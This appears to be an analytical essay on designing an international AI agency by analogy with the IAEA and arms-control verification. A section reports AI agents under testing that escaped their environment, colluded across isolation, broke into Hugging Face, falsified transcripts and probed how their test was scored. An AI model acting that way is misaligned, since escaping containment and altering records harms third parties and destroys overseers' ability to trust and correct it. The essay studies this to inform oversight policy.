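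In their mathematical model, one state may secretly arm and another may monitor it. Under a deal, the first state does not arm and the second makes concessions. Monitoring has to catch cheating often enough to deter the first state, but it must not give the second state such an advantage that it would rather attack, or build up its own arms, than keep the deal.

Invented numbers show how these requirements can collide. Let the two states have 10 units of value to share over time. A conflict now would give the monitoring state 4.5 and the other state 4, but the other state could expect 9 if it had armed first. In each period, an attempt to arm costs 0.1 and succeeds with probability 0.2, and both states value the next period at 0.9 of the present one. Without inspections, nobody would notice an attempt. With them, the monitoring state learns of an attempt with probability τ, but the inspections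 also shift aτ units of the value of a conflict in its favour. The inspected state keeps the deal if

0.9 × (0.2 + 0.8τ) × 1.5 ≥ 0.9 × 0.2 × (5 + aτ) − 0.1

The left side is the most it can lose if the deal ends, multiplied by the chance that this happens. The 1.5 is what the two states save by avoiding a conflict. The right side is the expected gain from arming, minus the cost.

The deal must also be worth at least as much as the best ways out of it. The monitoring state could attack in the next period, using what the inspectors had learned. The inspected state could shut the inspectors out and then try to arm. Together with the 1 unit available in the current period, these options must not exceed the total:

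1 + 0.9 × (4.5 + aτ) + 0.9 × (0.2 × 9 + 0.8 × 4) − 0.1 ≤ 10

If a is 0.5, inspections satisfy both conditions as long as they catch at least 54 per cent of attempts. If a is 1, they must catch between 59 and 61 per cent. If a is 2, they would have to catch at least 74 per cent to deter cheating but no more than 31 per cent to be safe, so no deal is possible.

Coe and Vaynman find the same pattern in history. Iraq had suspended its weapons programmes by 1996 but kept obstructing inspections. The sites inspectors most needed to see included Saddam Hussein's palaces and the office that ran his personal security, and the United States, which was trying to overthrow him, had infiltrated earlier inspection teams. Between the world wars, the great powers limited large warships, which spies could count in the shipyards. They did not limit aircraft or armies, because that would have required inspections,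 and Britain feared inspectors would discover how low its stocks had fallen.

In the 1980s the United States proposed "anytime anywhere" inspections of Soviet missile sites, then concluded that it could not accept such inspections itself. The 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles instead used a sensor at the factory gate. The sensor showed whether a departing missile was of the banned type without revealing the technical details of permitted missiles.

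These cases fit the theory well, but they do not rule out other explanations. Earlier scholars mostly blamed domestic politics, and Vaynman argues in a later book that changes of leadership and social unrest can make agreements possible, including some with intrusive verification.

Counting AI chips resembles counting warships, because the largest data centres are hard to hide and a count would reveal few secrets. Testing a model with its protections switched off is more like inspecting the palaces, because the evidence and the secrets are in the same place. A leak may also do more damage than revealing a tank's location would, because a rival that learns a better training method can use it. War on the Rocks' *When the world's at stake* adds that better AI analysis would help inspectors detect more cheating but also infer more about everything else. A proposal that cites the IAEA's record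 as evidence that states will accept safety tests overlooks this difference, because the inspections states accepted were mostly counts of nuclear material.

Coe and Vaynman suggest that a third party could do the monitoring and report only whether a state has complied. The IAEA works roughly like this. For this to work, both sides have to believe that the monitor is impartial and that their rival has no spies in it. The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues largely gives up this protection for members other than the United States and China.

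### Candour and penalties

Safety work depends on people reporting their own mistakes, and they are less willing to do so if they could lose their licence as a result. In 1975 the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) started a programme for reporting hazards and near misses. It soon decided that people would report more freely to somebody other than their regulator, so NASA took over collecting the reports in 1976. NASA removes the names before passing anything on. The FAA does not use the reports to punish anyone, except in cases of accidents and crimes. It also normally waives the penalty for an unintentional violation if the pilot reported it within ten days.

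A 2001 Danish law required air traffic controllers to report incidents and protected those who did. Reports rose from about 15 a year to more than 900 in the first year. Because the duty and the protection were introduced together, it is impossible to tell how much each contributed to the rise, and more reports do not prove that flying became safer. But many incidents probably went unreported before the law. The World Association of Nuclear Operators, which nuclear operators founded after the Chernobyl accident, follows a similar principle by keeping its peer review reports confidential.

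Penalties seem to discourage candour more than compulsion does. After a crash, the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) can demand records and examine the wreckage without the airline's consent. But it cannot fine the airline or ground its aircraft, and US law bars the use of its reports in lawsuits for damages. An AI agency with compulsory access could likewise get candid answers if it left punishment to others and staff trusted it to keep doing so.

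Under the Conditional AI Safety Treaty, a bad test result can stop a company's project, so an engineer who records that a model behaved strangely may be giving the safety institute a reason to order a pause. This could discourage engineers from recording problems. The authority OpenAI proposed in 2023 would have had the same difficulty.

Aviation's methods may also work less well for AI. Global Issues' *UN panel calls for stronger safeguards as AI agents advance* (2026) reports that the UN's scientific panel on AI reviewed incident reporting in aviation and medicine. One of its members, Qinghua Lu, warned that such practices may not be enough as AI agents become harder to monitor. Incident reporting depends on people knowing what went wrong, as pilots usually do, but engineers may not know if an agent has hidden its actions from them.

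### Assistance and the spread of capability

Assistance attracts states that have little to gain from inspections, but the help they value most may provide the capability that the agency wants to contain. Studies disagree about how much nuclear assistance has contributed to weapons programmes, though they suggest that the kind of help and its conditions matter. With AI, it is harder to tell harmless help from dangerous help. Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari (2026) point out in *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?* that the nerve agent sarin has no civilian use, whereas the same cluster of chips can train both medical models and cyberweapons.

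For example, an agency might give a member 2,000 chips for its hospitals. If the chips ran at the speed assumed in the earlier examples and were connected by a fast enough network, they could reach the draft agreement's training limit of 10^24 FLOP in about two weeks. Assistance on this scale would therefore create a new site for inspectors to watch in each recipient country. The IAEA's 1956 Statute dealt with the same problem by making safeguards a condition of receiving a reactor.

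An agency could avoid the problem by supplying no chips, but then it would have less to offer. Coe and Vaynman describe an extreme version of this choice, in which the interwar powers could have banned all motor vehicles, including civilian ones. That ban would have been easier to check than a limit on military vehicles, but it might have harmed their economies too much.

Leaving out assistance also affects consent. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (Rost, 2026) attributes the legitimacy of IAEA safeguards partly to the access to civilian nuclear technology that states get in exchange for accepting them. An AI agency with IAEA-style inspections but no technology to offer, as OpenAI proposed in 2023, could not count on the same acceptance.

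### The Hugging Face breach

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability escaped their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another exchanged messages, and about 700 of them joined the attack. Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion. OpenAI (2026) explained that it had deliberately left off some model protections to measure what the models could do. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* states that the model mainly responsible was a research prototype that the company never intended to release.

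A safeguards-style body that counted chips would probably have noticed nothing, because no chips were missing and the agents were taking a test, not carrying out the kind of large training run it would look for. The inspectors might have known from earlier declarations that the prototype existed and how much compute had gone into it. They could have required OpenAI to correct its chip register, but not to repair its test environment. They would have correctly told other states that the company's declarations were in order.

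Inspectors who monitored chip use continuously, as in the draft agreement, might have noticed unusual activity, but they would have needed reliable records to interpret it. Wijk and colleagues found that agents had falsified small parts of roughly 7 per cent of the transcripts they evaluated. Nuclear inspectors are prepared for an operator that falsifies its ledger, but here the systems under test altered the records, so the operator needed protection from falsification as much as an inspector would have.

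OpenAI did invite outside reviewers afterwards. Two staff members of METR, which evaluates AI models, and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent a total of six days at the company, without payment from OpenAI. They questioned staff and received more than a thousand unredacted transcripts, much deeper access than a chip count requires. They also improved on OpenAI's first account, published in July, which said that the models wanted the solutions to the test. The reviewers concluded that the models had mainly wanted to find out how the test was scored.

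OpenAI set the limits of this access. The review concentrated on 7 to 13 July, the period OpenAI had asked for, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). It excluded earlier incidents during training, the later compromise of OpenAI's infrastructure, and the planned remedies. OpenAI could also remove almost any non-public information from the published text, though the reviewers wrote that, except where noted, it had removed nothing important to their conclusions.

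Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI had missed or failed to act on several earlier signs that its models were breaking out of test environments. Safety reviews typically cover how staff respond to such signs, but this one largely did not. A team invited in the spring could have asked about it and would probably have found problems, since the UN panel concluded that basic cybersecurity practices had been overlooked, but the team could only have recommended changes.

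METR now also wants investigators to establish whether particular training runs reinforced the misbehaviour and whether the developer's remedies would work, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. This would require deep access and could take weeks or months. A reader commenting on the LessWrong copy of the reviewers' report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior*, went further and asked for access like the NTSB's after serious incidents, required by law if companies will not grant it. These investigations would still be about safety, but the company could no longer choose what the investigators saw.

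An assistance programme would have seen only what Hugging Face chose to show it. It could have sent experts or defensive tools and set conditions for their use. OpenAI itself gave Hugging Face access to cyber-capable models to help it improve its defences. This help is both valuable and risky because the models are good at finding weaknesses. The risk is small with Hugging Face, which had already begun its own investigation using open-source models. An agency that gave the same access to security teams in 150 countries would have to trust many more people.

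The breach also shows what some of the proposals in the table would miss. Accascina's unit would test models before release, so OpenAI would have had no reason to submit a prototype it was keeping to itself. Restricting deployment, as OpenAI's 2023 authority could, would not have helped either, but that authority's control over security might have. The Conditional AI Safety Treaty covers models during development and could have applied if the prototype had passed the compute threshold. The International AI Organization would have asked whether American law required anyone to check how companies contain the agents they test.

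### Membership and inspection rights

An agency needs many members to represent the world, but a larger agreement may give states a right to be consulted and to complain while weakening the powers of inspection. Researchers using Uppsala University's database of arms control agreements have found evidence for and against this.

*Trust but Quantify* (Wan, Miars and colleagues, 2026) scores the verification in 31 agreements from 0 to 100, using six features that include the number of mechanisms, the depth of access and whether inspections happen automatically. The highest scores went to START I (58.7), New START (56.8) and the 1987 missile treaty (53.7), all negotiated between Washington and Moscow. Wan and colleagues conclude that agreements with many parties have weaker verification even when the weapons are equally dangerous.

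Their examples only partly support this. The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran has the next-highest score, 48.8. Seven states negotiated it, although only Iran had to accept the inspections. The Open Skies Treaty, under which more than 30 states allowed unarmed observation flights over their territory, scored 36.5, above the average for treaties on high-risk weapons.

The low scores have different causes. The Biological Weapons Convention (18.8) fits the claim well, since its members can consult one another and complain to the Security Council but have no inspectorate. The Antarctic Treaty (17.4) does not fit, because it gives observers complete freedom of access to all areas of Antarctica at any time. Only the consultative parties, about half of the members, may appoint these observers, and they also have the most say in decisions.

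The scoring itself may favour bilateral treaties. One of the six features concerns "national technical means", such as a state's own satellites. Andersson Sundén and colleagues found ten clauses forbidding interference with these means, all in bilateral treaties. Wan and colleagues give this feature less weight than access, so it probably explains only a small part of the gap.

The same database also contains evidence against the claim. *Who Watches?*, by Chennery, Rakhmatulla and colleagues, examined 99 verification mechanisms, 13 of which served to challenge a suspected violation. International bodies carried out about 21 of the 99, including nine of the 13 challenge mechanisms. Challenge mechanisms were thus roughly four in ten of the international ones, compared with one in twenty of those in which states inspect each other. International inspectors also tended to have access to wider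 areas, while states inspecting each other looked more closely at particular items. Larger agreements therefore seem to change the kind of inspection more than they remove inspection.

A right to demand inspections is of little use if no state exercises it. The Chemical Weapons Convention lets any of its 193 members demand an inspection of another at short notice, and the accused state cannot refuse, but no member has ever demanded one. Andersson Sundén and colleagues observe that such inspections do not happen when the suspected violator is backed by a great power. For AI, they propose that unusual patterns in compute use should trigger an inspection automatically, so that no government has to make the accusation. Every member, including the United States and China, would have to agree to this in advance.

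The inspectors would also need enough expertise to understand what they saw, and people with that expertise may be hard to recruit on an inspector's salary. Andersson Sundén and colleagues put the pay of IAEA and chemical weapons inspectors at $80,000 to $130,000 a year, while senior engineers working on frontier AI may earn $500,000 to $3 million.

Wan and colleagues attribute the strong American-Soviet treaties to political symmetry, meaning that each side had the incentive and the means to insist on rigorous checks. Most members of an AI agency would have no such leverage over the United States or China. The Non-Proliferation Treaty has about 190 parties and intrusive inspections, but it exempts the five nuclear-weapon states from compulsory safeguards. An AI agency with wide membership is therefore more likely to exempt the United States and China than to have weak inspection rights for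 everyone.

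## Whether one agency should hold all the functions

The conflicts over secrets, candour and the spread of technology are reasons to keep inspections, safety reviews and assistance apart. But the governments that founded the IAEA deliberately combined them. At the time, Röhrlich notes, several leading figures of the early nuclear age thought nobody could stop nuclear weapons from spreading. Nearly every state without nuclear weapons has since accepted inspectors, probably in part because assistance came with inspections.

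### The bargain in the Non-Proliferation Treaty

Inspections take up a state's time and money and reveal some of its secrets, while much of the benefit goes to other countries. A government therefore needs a reason to accept them. In his Atoms for Peace speech, Eisenhower proposed that the nuclear powers hand over some of their uranium and fissile material to an international agency, which would distribute it for uses such as medicine, farming and electricity. The IAEA's 1956 Statute added checks on individual projects.

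The NPT widened this exchange in two articles. Article III requires non-nuclear-weapon states to accept safeguards. It also forbids every party to supply them with nuclear material, or with equipment designed for processing it, unless the material will be under safeguards. Article IV affirms an "inalienable right" to use nuclear energy for peaceful purposes and requires parties to help others do so if they can, with particular regard to developing regions.

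Suppose a government in 1970 wanted a nuclear power station but not a bomb. It gained little by staying out of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, because suppliers inside the treaty could sell it fuel only under safeguards anyway. Joining gave it a claim to assistance and some assurance that its neighbours were not building bombs.

This link between help and inspection is looser than in the project agreements, because states in the NPT must accept safeguards whether or not they receive help, and Article IV does not specify how much help anyone should give. Pakistan never joined the treaty but still receives technical cooperation from the IAEA. The bargain mattered most while governments were deciding whether to join.

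*Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett et al., 2024) compares five international security agreements and finds that the IAEA and the chemical weapons organisation both use shared benefits to attract members. The START treaties between Washington and Moscow offered no such benefits, yet START I let each side keep inspectors around the clock at certain facilities on the other side. Each government accepted this because it got the same access in return. The United States and China could make a similar exchange over AI. A country without large data centres has no comparable access to offer in return, so assistance may be the only thing that makes membership worthwhile for it.

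When governments negotiated the IAEA's Statute in 1956, the Indian physicist Homi Bhabha objected that tying safeguards to assistance would burden poorer countries, while states that could build their own reactors would avoid them. The NPT later addressed part of this objection by covering all of a non-nuclear-weapon state's nuclear material, whoever supplied it, but it exempted the five nuclear-weapon states. An AI agency that inspected only the countries it helped would miss the leading developers.

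The argument so far supports putting inspection and assistance in one agreement. The IAEA's fuel bank gives a possible reason for one agency to run both as well. The Agency owns a reserve of low-enriched uranium in Kazakhstan, from which a member can buy if its commercial supply breaks down. The buyer must have a comprehensive safeguards agreement in force and no unresolved safeguards problem. Because the IAEA both owns the fuel and draws the safeguards conclusion, it does not have to pass confidential evidence to another organisation before a sale. An AI agency with a reserve of computing time could work the same way.

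A shared budget also gives governments that mainly want assistance and governments that mainly want inspections some leverage over each other, because each group has to support funding for both.

### One team at Zaporizhzhia

The IAEA's work at the Zaporizhzhia nuclear power plant in Ukraine shows the practical value of having different specialists in one organisation. Russian forces have controlled the plant, Europe's largest, since March 2022. When the first IAEA team set out that August, the IAEA announced that it would assess the damage, the safety and security systems and the working conditions of the control room staff, and it separately listed "urgent safeguards activities".

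IAEA staff have been at the plant continuously since 1 September 2022. According to a report by the IAEA (2024), each rotation lasts about five weeks and has up to five people, who together cover safety, security and safeguards. They walk through the reactor buildings, measure radiation and check the information they get from the plant. When the automatic transfer of data from nearby radiation monitors broke down, they passed on the readings themselves. The Agency also recommended diesel-fired steam boilers, which allowed the plant to put all six reactors into cold shutdown and still have steam for treating radioactive waste. In its first two years, the wider assistance programme delivered equipment worth more than €10 million to Ukraine.

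Three separate agencies would each have had to get their staff across a front line and negotiate with both governments. Grossi, the Agency's head, met the presidents of Ukraine and Russia within a month of each other in early 2024. The Agency has also arranged local ceasefires so that engineers can repair power lines to the Zaporizhzhia plant. During the fifth, in March 2026, they restored a backup line, according to an IAEA update on ReliefWeb (2026). That line failed again on 25 November, and the plant switched to its emergency generators for the 28th time since the war began. Report's *IAEA seeks local ceasefire after Ukraine's Zaporizhzhia plant loses external power* (2026) adds that the Agency was then negotiating a ninth ceasefire. In the *ENSREG WENRA Statement on Ukraine* (2026), two groups of European nuclear regulators expressed appreciation for the missions and for Grossi's part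 in the ceasefire talks.

The functions have kept their separate legal bases even here. IAEA staff stay at Ukraine's plants under an assistance programme that Ukraine requested, whereas safeguards inspections need no request. In practice, Russian forces decide where everyone may go. The IAEA reported that its staff could not enter some areas. In September 2024 its General Conference called on Russia to give the mission unrestricted access for both safety reporting and safeguards (IAEA, 2025).

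A joint presence is also risky, because a host that resents a finding about nuclear material can retaliate against the safety experts who came with the inspectors. The host can also choose which part of the work to acknowledge. TASS's *Regular rotation of IAEA inspectors takes place at Zaporozhye NPP* quotes a plant statement that says the four members of the 37th team had come to monitor "operational safety" and does not mention safeguards.

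A combined AI agency could send chip inspectors, model testers and security engineers together after an incident such as the Hugging Face breach, but it would still need a right of entry for each group.

### Regulators and promoters

The usual argument for separating promotion from regulation is that an official whose job is to get reactors built has a reason to overlook safety problems, such as a faulty cooling pump. Article 8(2) of the Convention on Nuclear Safety, reproduced in the Centre for International Law's *1994 Convention on Nuclear Safety* (1994), requires each party to ensure "an effective separation" between its regulator's functions and those of any body that promotes or uses nuclear energy.

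The IAEA both promotes nuclear energy and sets safety standards, and it provides the convention's secretariat. Its delegation to the 1994 conference that adopted the convention included the head of its "Department of Nuclear Energy and Safety", according to an IAEA record. The Agency has since given safety and security a department of their own. The head of that department and the head of safeguards both travelled to the Zaporizhzhya plant in 2022, according to a photo caption reproduced in WordDisk's *IAEA Mission to Zaporizhzhya (2022) A*. Both worked under the same Director General.

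This arrangement does not breach Article 8(2), because the convention defines a regulator as a body that a state has authorised to license nuclear plants, and the IAEA licenses none. The reason for the rule may still apply to the agency.

The United States learned from its Atomic Energy Commission why promotion and regulation should be separate. From 1954, the commission had to both encourage civilian nuclear power and license the plants. Public hearings on emergency cooling in 1972 and 1973 revealed that some of the commission's own experts doubted its rules. Congress abolished the commission in 1974. It gave licensing to the new Nuclear Regulatory Commission, and research and development to an agency that later became part of the Department of Energy.

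Japan had ratified the Convention on Nuclear Safety in the 1990s, but its regulator still belonged to the economy ministry, which promoted nuclear power. In 2007 an IAEA team invited by Japan found the regulator effectively independent, but suggested making its independence clearer in law. A Japanese parliamentary inquiry blamed the 2011 Fukushima accident on collusion between the government, the regulators and the plant's operator. In 2012 Japan replaced the regulator with a new authority outside the economy ministry.

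These cases are good evidence that combining promotion with licensing damages trust, and some evidence that it damages safety. They do not prove that separation prevents accidents, and the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979 happened under the new American regulator. The 2007 review is also hard to interpret. The IAEA team may have been lenient because the Agency promotes nuclear energy, or it may have seen just what an invited team usually sees.

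National experience applies to an international body to the extent that the body has a regulator's powers. The American commission could let an unsafe plant open. The IAEA can at worst write weak standards or an insufficiently critical report, because national regulators still decide whether a plant opens. An AI agency that could restrict deployment, as OpenAI proposed in 2023, would be much more like the American commission. If it also had to spread the benefits of AI, it would face the same temptation to approve a product of doubtful safety.

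Neither Japan nor the United States separated safety from safeguards. Japan's new authority took over the domestic side of safeguards in 2013, in addition to safety and security, and the American regulator also handles all three at the plants it licenses. Their reforms therefore support separating promotion from oversight, but they are not evidence against putting chip inspectors and safety testers in one body. The objection to combining those two roles is that it would reduce candour.

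### Belfield's agency and treaty

Belfield proposes two institutions based on nuclear ones. His "IAEA for AI", the International AI Agency, would harmonise countries' rules for frontier models and monitor whether countries and companies follow them. His "NPT for AI", the Secure Chips Agreement, would commit its members not to export large quantities of the most advanced chips to any state that the agency had not found compliant.

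In Belfield's proposal, the agency would judge compliance and the exporting states would impose any penalties based on its judgement. He would still keep the IAEA's functions together in one agency, with a "dual mandate" to set standards and inspect, and also to promote research and access to AI.

Suppose the agency found in March that a country's regulator had never checked its two largest data centres, and 20,000 chips were due to arrive there in April. The exporting states would have to agree quickly on whether the finding was serious enough to stop the delivery, and would later have to agree on when to resume. Belfield expects that only a few states would need to participate actively in the agreement, because the main steps in making such chips take place in the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea. But if one of them ignored the finding, the others would lose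 sales without achieving much.

The two institutions would also have to share records. Belfield suggests a chip registry could start with reports from six companies, including Nvidia and TSMC. The export agreement would use the registry to catch smuggling, and the agency's auditors would need it to know which data centres to visit. Future chips might need regular signed certificates to keep working, and the members would then have to decide who could withhold them.

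The penalty would probably hurt a country that wants to stay at the frontier, because advanced chips go out of date within a few years and the country would have to keep buying them. It would also be narrow, covering fewer than one in 400,000 chips according to an estimate Belfield cites.

Belfield says Article III of the NPT restricts what can be exported to states that have not been found compliant with IAEA safeguards, but the article requires only that the exported material be under safeguards. Under the agreement he proposes, a country's whole supply of advanced chips would depend on whether the agency found it compliant, so governments would have a strong reason to lobby the agency. Agency staff running an access programme in a country might also hesitate to find that country non-compliant.

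His paper also describes an American-led partnership of allied governments and companies that would train frontier models together. He thinks the agency would more likely consist of American allies, without China. Much the same governments could then build the most advanced models, write the standards for them and decide who gets the chips. This would put them in the position of the old Atomic Energy Commission, although several organisations would share the work.

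### The four institutions of Ho and colleagues

*International Institutions for Advanced AI*, a 2023 paper by Lewis Ho and ten co-authors, instead groups functions, such as setting standards or giving countries access to AI, into four possible institutions. The last column of the table shows the coordination each institution would require.

| Institution | Main work | Some precedents in the paper | What it would depend on |
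|---|---|---|---|
| Commission on Frontier AI | Expert agreement on opportunities and risks | The UN's climate panel | Research, which the Safety Project could supply |
| Advanced AI Governance Organization | Standards, help in applying them, perhaps monitoring | The IAEA, ICAO, the Financial Action Task Force | Agreement on the risks, and something to offer those who join |
| Frontier AI Collaborative | Developing or buying AI systems and giving countries access | The vaccine alliance Gavi, the IAEA's fuel bank | Companies' technology, and findings on which countries comply |
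| AI Safety Project | Technical research on making AI reliable and hard to misuse | The physics laboratory CERN, the fusion project ITER | Access to companies' models |

The most useful separation is between the Governance Organization and the Collaborative. If the Collaborative supplied a model to hospitals in 80 countries and someone found a serious fault in it, the Collaborative's managers would have to admit that they had distributed a dangerous product. The Governance Organization could more easily say that the model was dangerous, because it had not chosen it.

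But Ho and colleagues also suggest offering access to the Collaborative's technology as a reward for joining a system of rules. The Collaborative would then have to cut off a country when another organisation found it in breach, though the Collaborative's private partners might prefer to keep a paying customer. The two bodies would need to agree on what form a finding should take, a deadline for acting on it, and a way for the country to appeal. The IAEA can settle such matters internally for its fuel bank.

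The paper also leaves some functions together. The Governance Organization would help national regulators and might also monitor them, so the same official could advise a regulator and later report it. How serious a problem this would be depends on the type of monitoring. The paper's examples range from self-reporting, as in the Paris climate agreement, to inspections of large data centres that would partly resemble IAEA safeguards.

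Dividing the work can also cause delays. "International Institutions for Advanced AI" predicts that international standard-setting will be slow and warns that politics could prevent the Commission from reaching agreement. If the Governance Organization had to wait for the Commission's view of a risk before setting a standard, the two delays would add up. It could start with provisional standards, but governments that disputed the risk could reject those more easily.

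Ho and colleagues discuss possible mergers and do not claim that their grouping is the best one. For example, either the Commission or the Collaborative could take on the Safety Project's research. Neither merger would join the Governance Organization to the Collaborative, the pairing closest to the IAEA's own combination of functions. American and Japanese experience supports keeping those two apart. Belfield's design gives up the protection that separation provides, but a single agency could more easily make access depend on compliance.

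### Is the name harmless shorthand?

People who call for an "IAEA for AI" may reply that they use the phrase as shorthand for an international body with technical staff and some authority, not as a blueprint, and that negotiators can work out the rest.

The IAEA's history partly supports this defence. "Atoms for Peace" was also a slogan, and the agency never became the large store of fissile material that Eisenhower described in his 1953 speech. The speech still started negotiations, which took nearly three years. Its vagueness did little damage because every government could read the Statute's articles on safeguards before signing.

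Something similar has happened with AI. In mid-2023, companies, academics, the Pope, Guterres and others called for an "IAEA for AI". Belfield writes that these calls lacked a substantive proposal and drew criticism. Researchers have since written several detailed proposals, including his own and the scheme for certifying states. They might have written them without the slogan, but it gave them something to develop or argue against.

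The phrase "IAEA for AI" becomes harmful when people count endorsements before a text has been drafted. At a summit, one government might want inspectors in foreign data centres, a second might want chips and training, and a third might want voluntary standards. All three could sign a statement calling for an "IAEA for AI" while agreeing only on the name. When drafting began, the first might propose to withhold chips from the second until inspectors had visited, and the third might refuse to admit any inspectors. The statement's sponsors could discover these disagreements beforehand by asking each government whether it would accept the others' versions.

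Ho and colleagues cite the IAEA as a precedent for the Governance Organization and the IAEA's fuel bank as a precedent for the Collaborative. Two officials who read their paper could therefore both ask for an "IAEA for AI" but want different institutions.

A diplomat might answer that states often cannot reach agreement without some ambiguity. Article IV of the NPT, for example, affirms a right to peaceful nuclear energy without mentioning uranium enrichment. Iran has long claimed that the right includes enrichment, which the United States has long denied. Röhrlich observes that most proliferation crises have centred on disagreements over where to draw the line between peaceful and dangerous uses. More precise wording might have avoided some of these disputes, but it might also have prevented the treaty. Such a compromise is defensible if the parties know what they have left open and have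 a way to settle it later.

Many people who call for an "IAEA for AI" do not seem to realize that they have left open which of the IAEA's functions they mean. Belfield is more careful than most, but he uses "safeguards" to mean safety standards, and writes that the IAEA monitors the safety and security of power plants to see whether firms and states comply with them. He also cites the Agency's membership, then 178 states, as a sign that its safeguards are widely respected "even with intrusive inspections". Membership alone does not subject a state to inspections, so a government that relied on this figure would expect negotiations to be much easier than they were likely to be.
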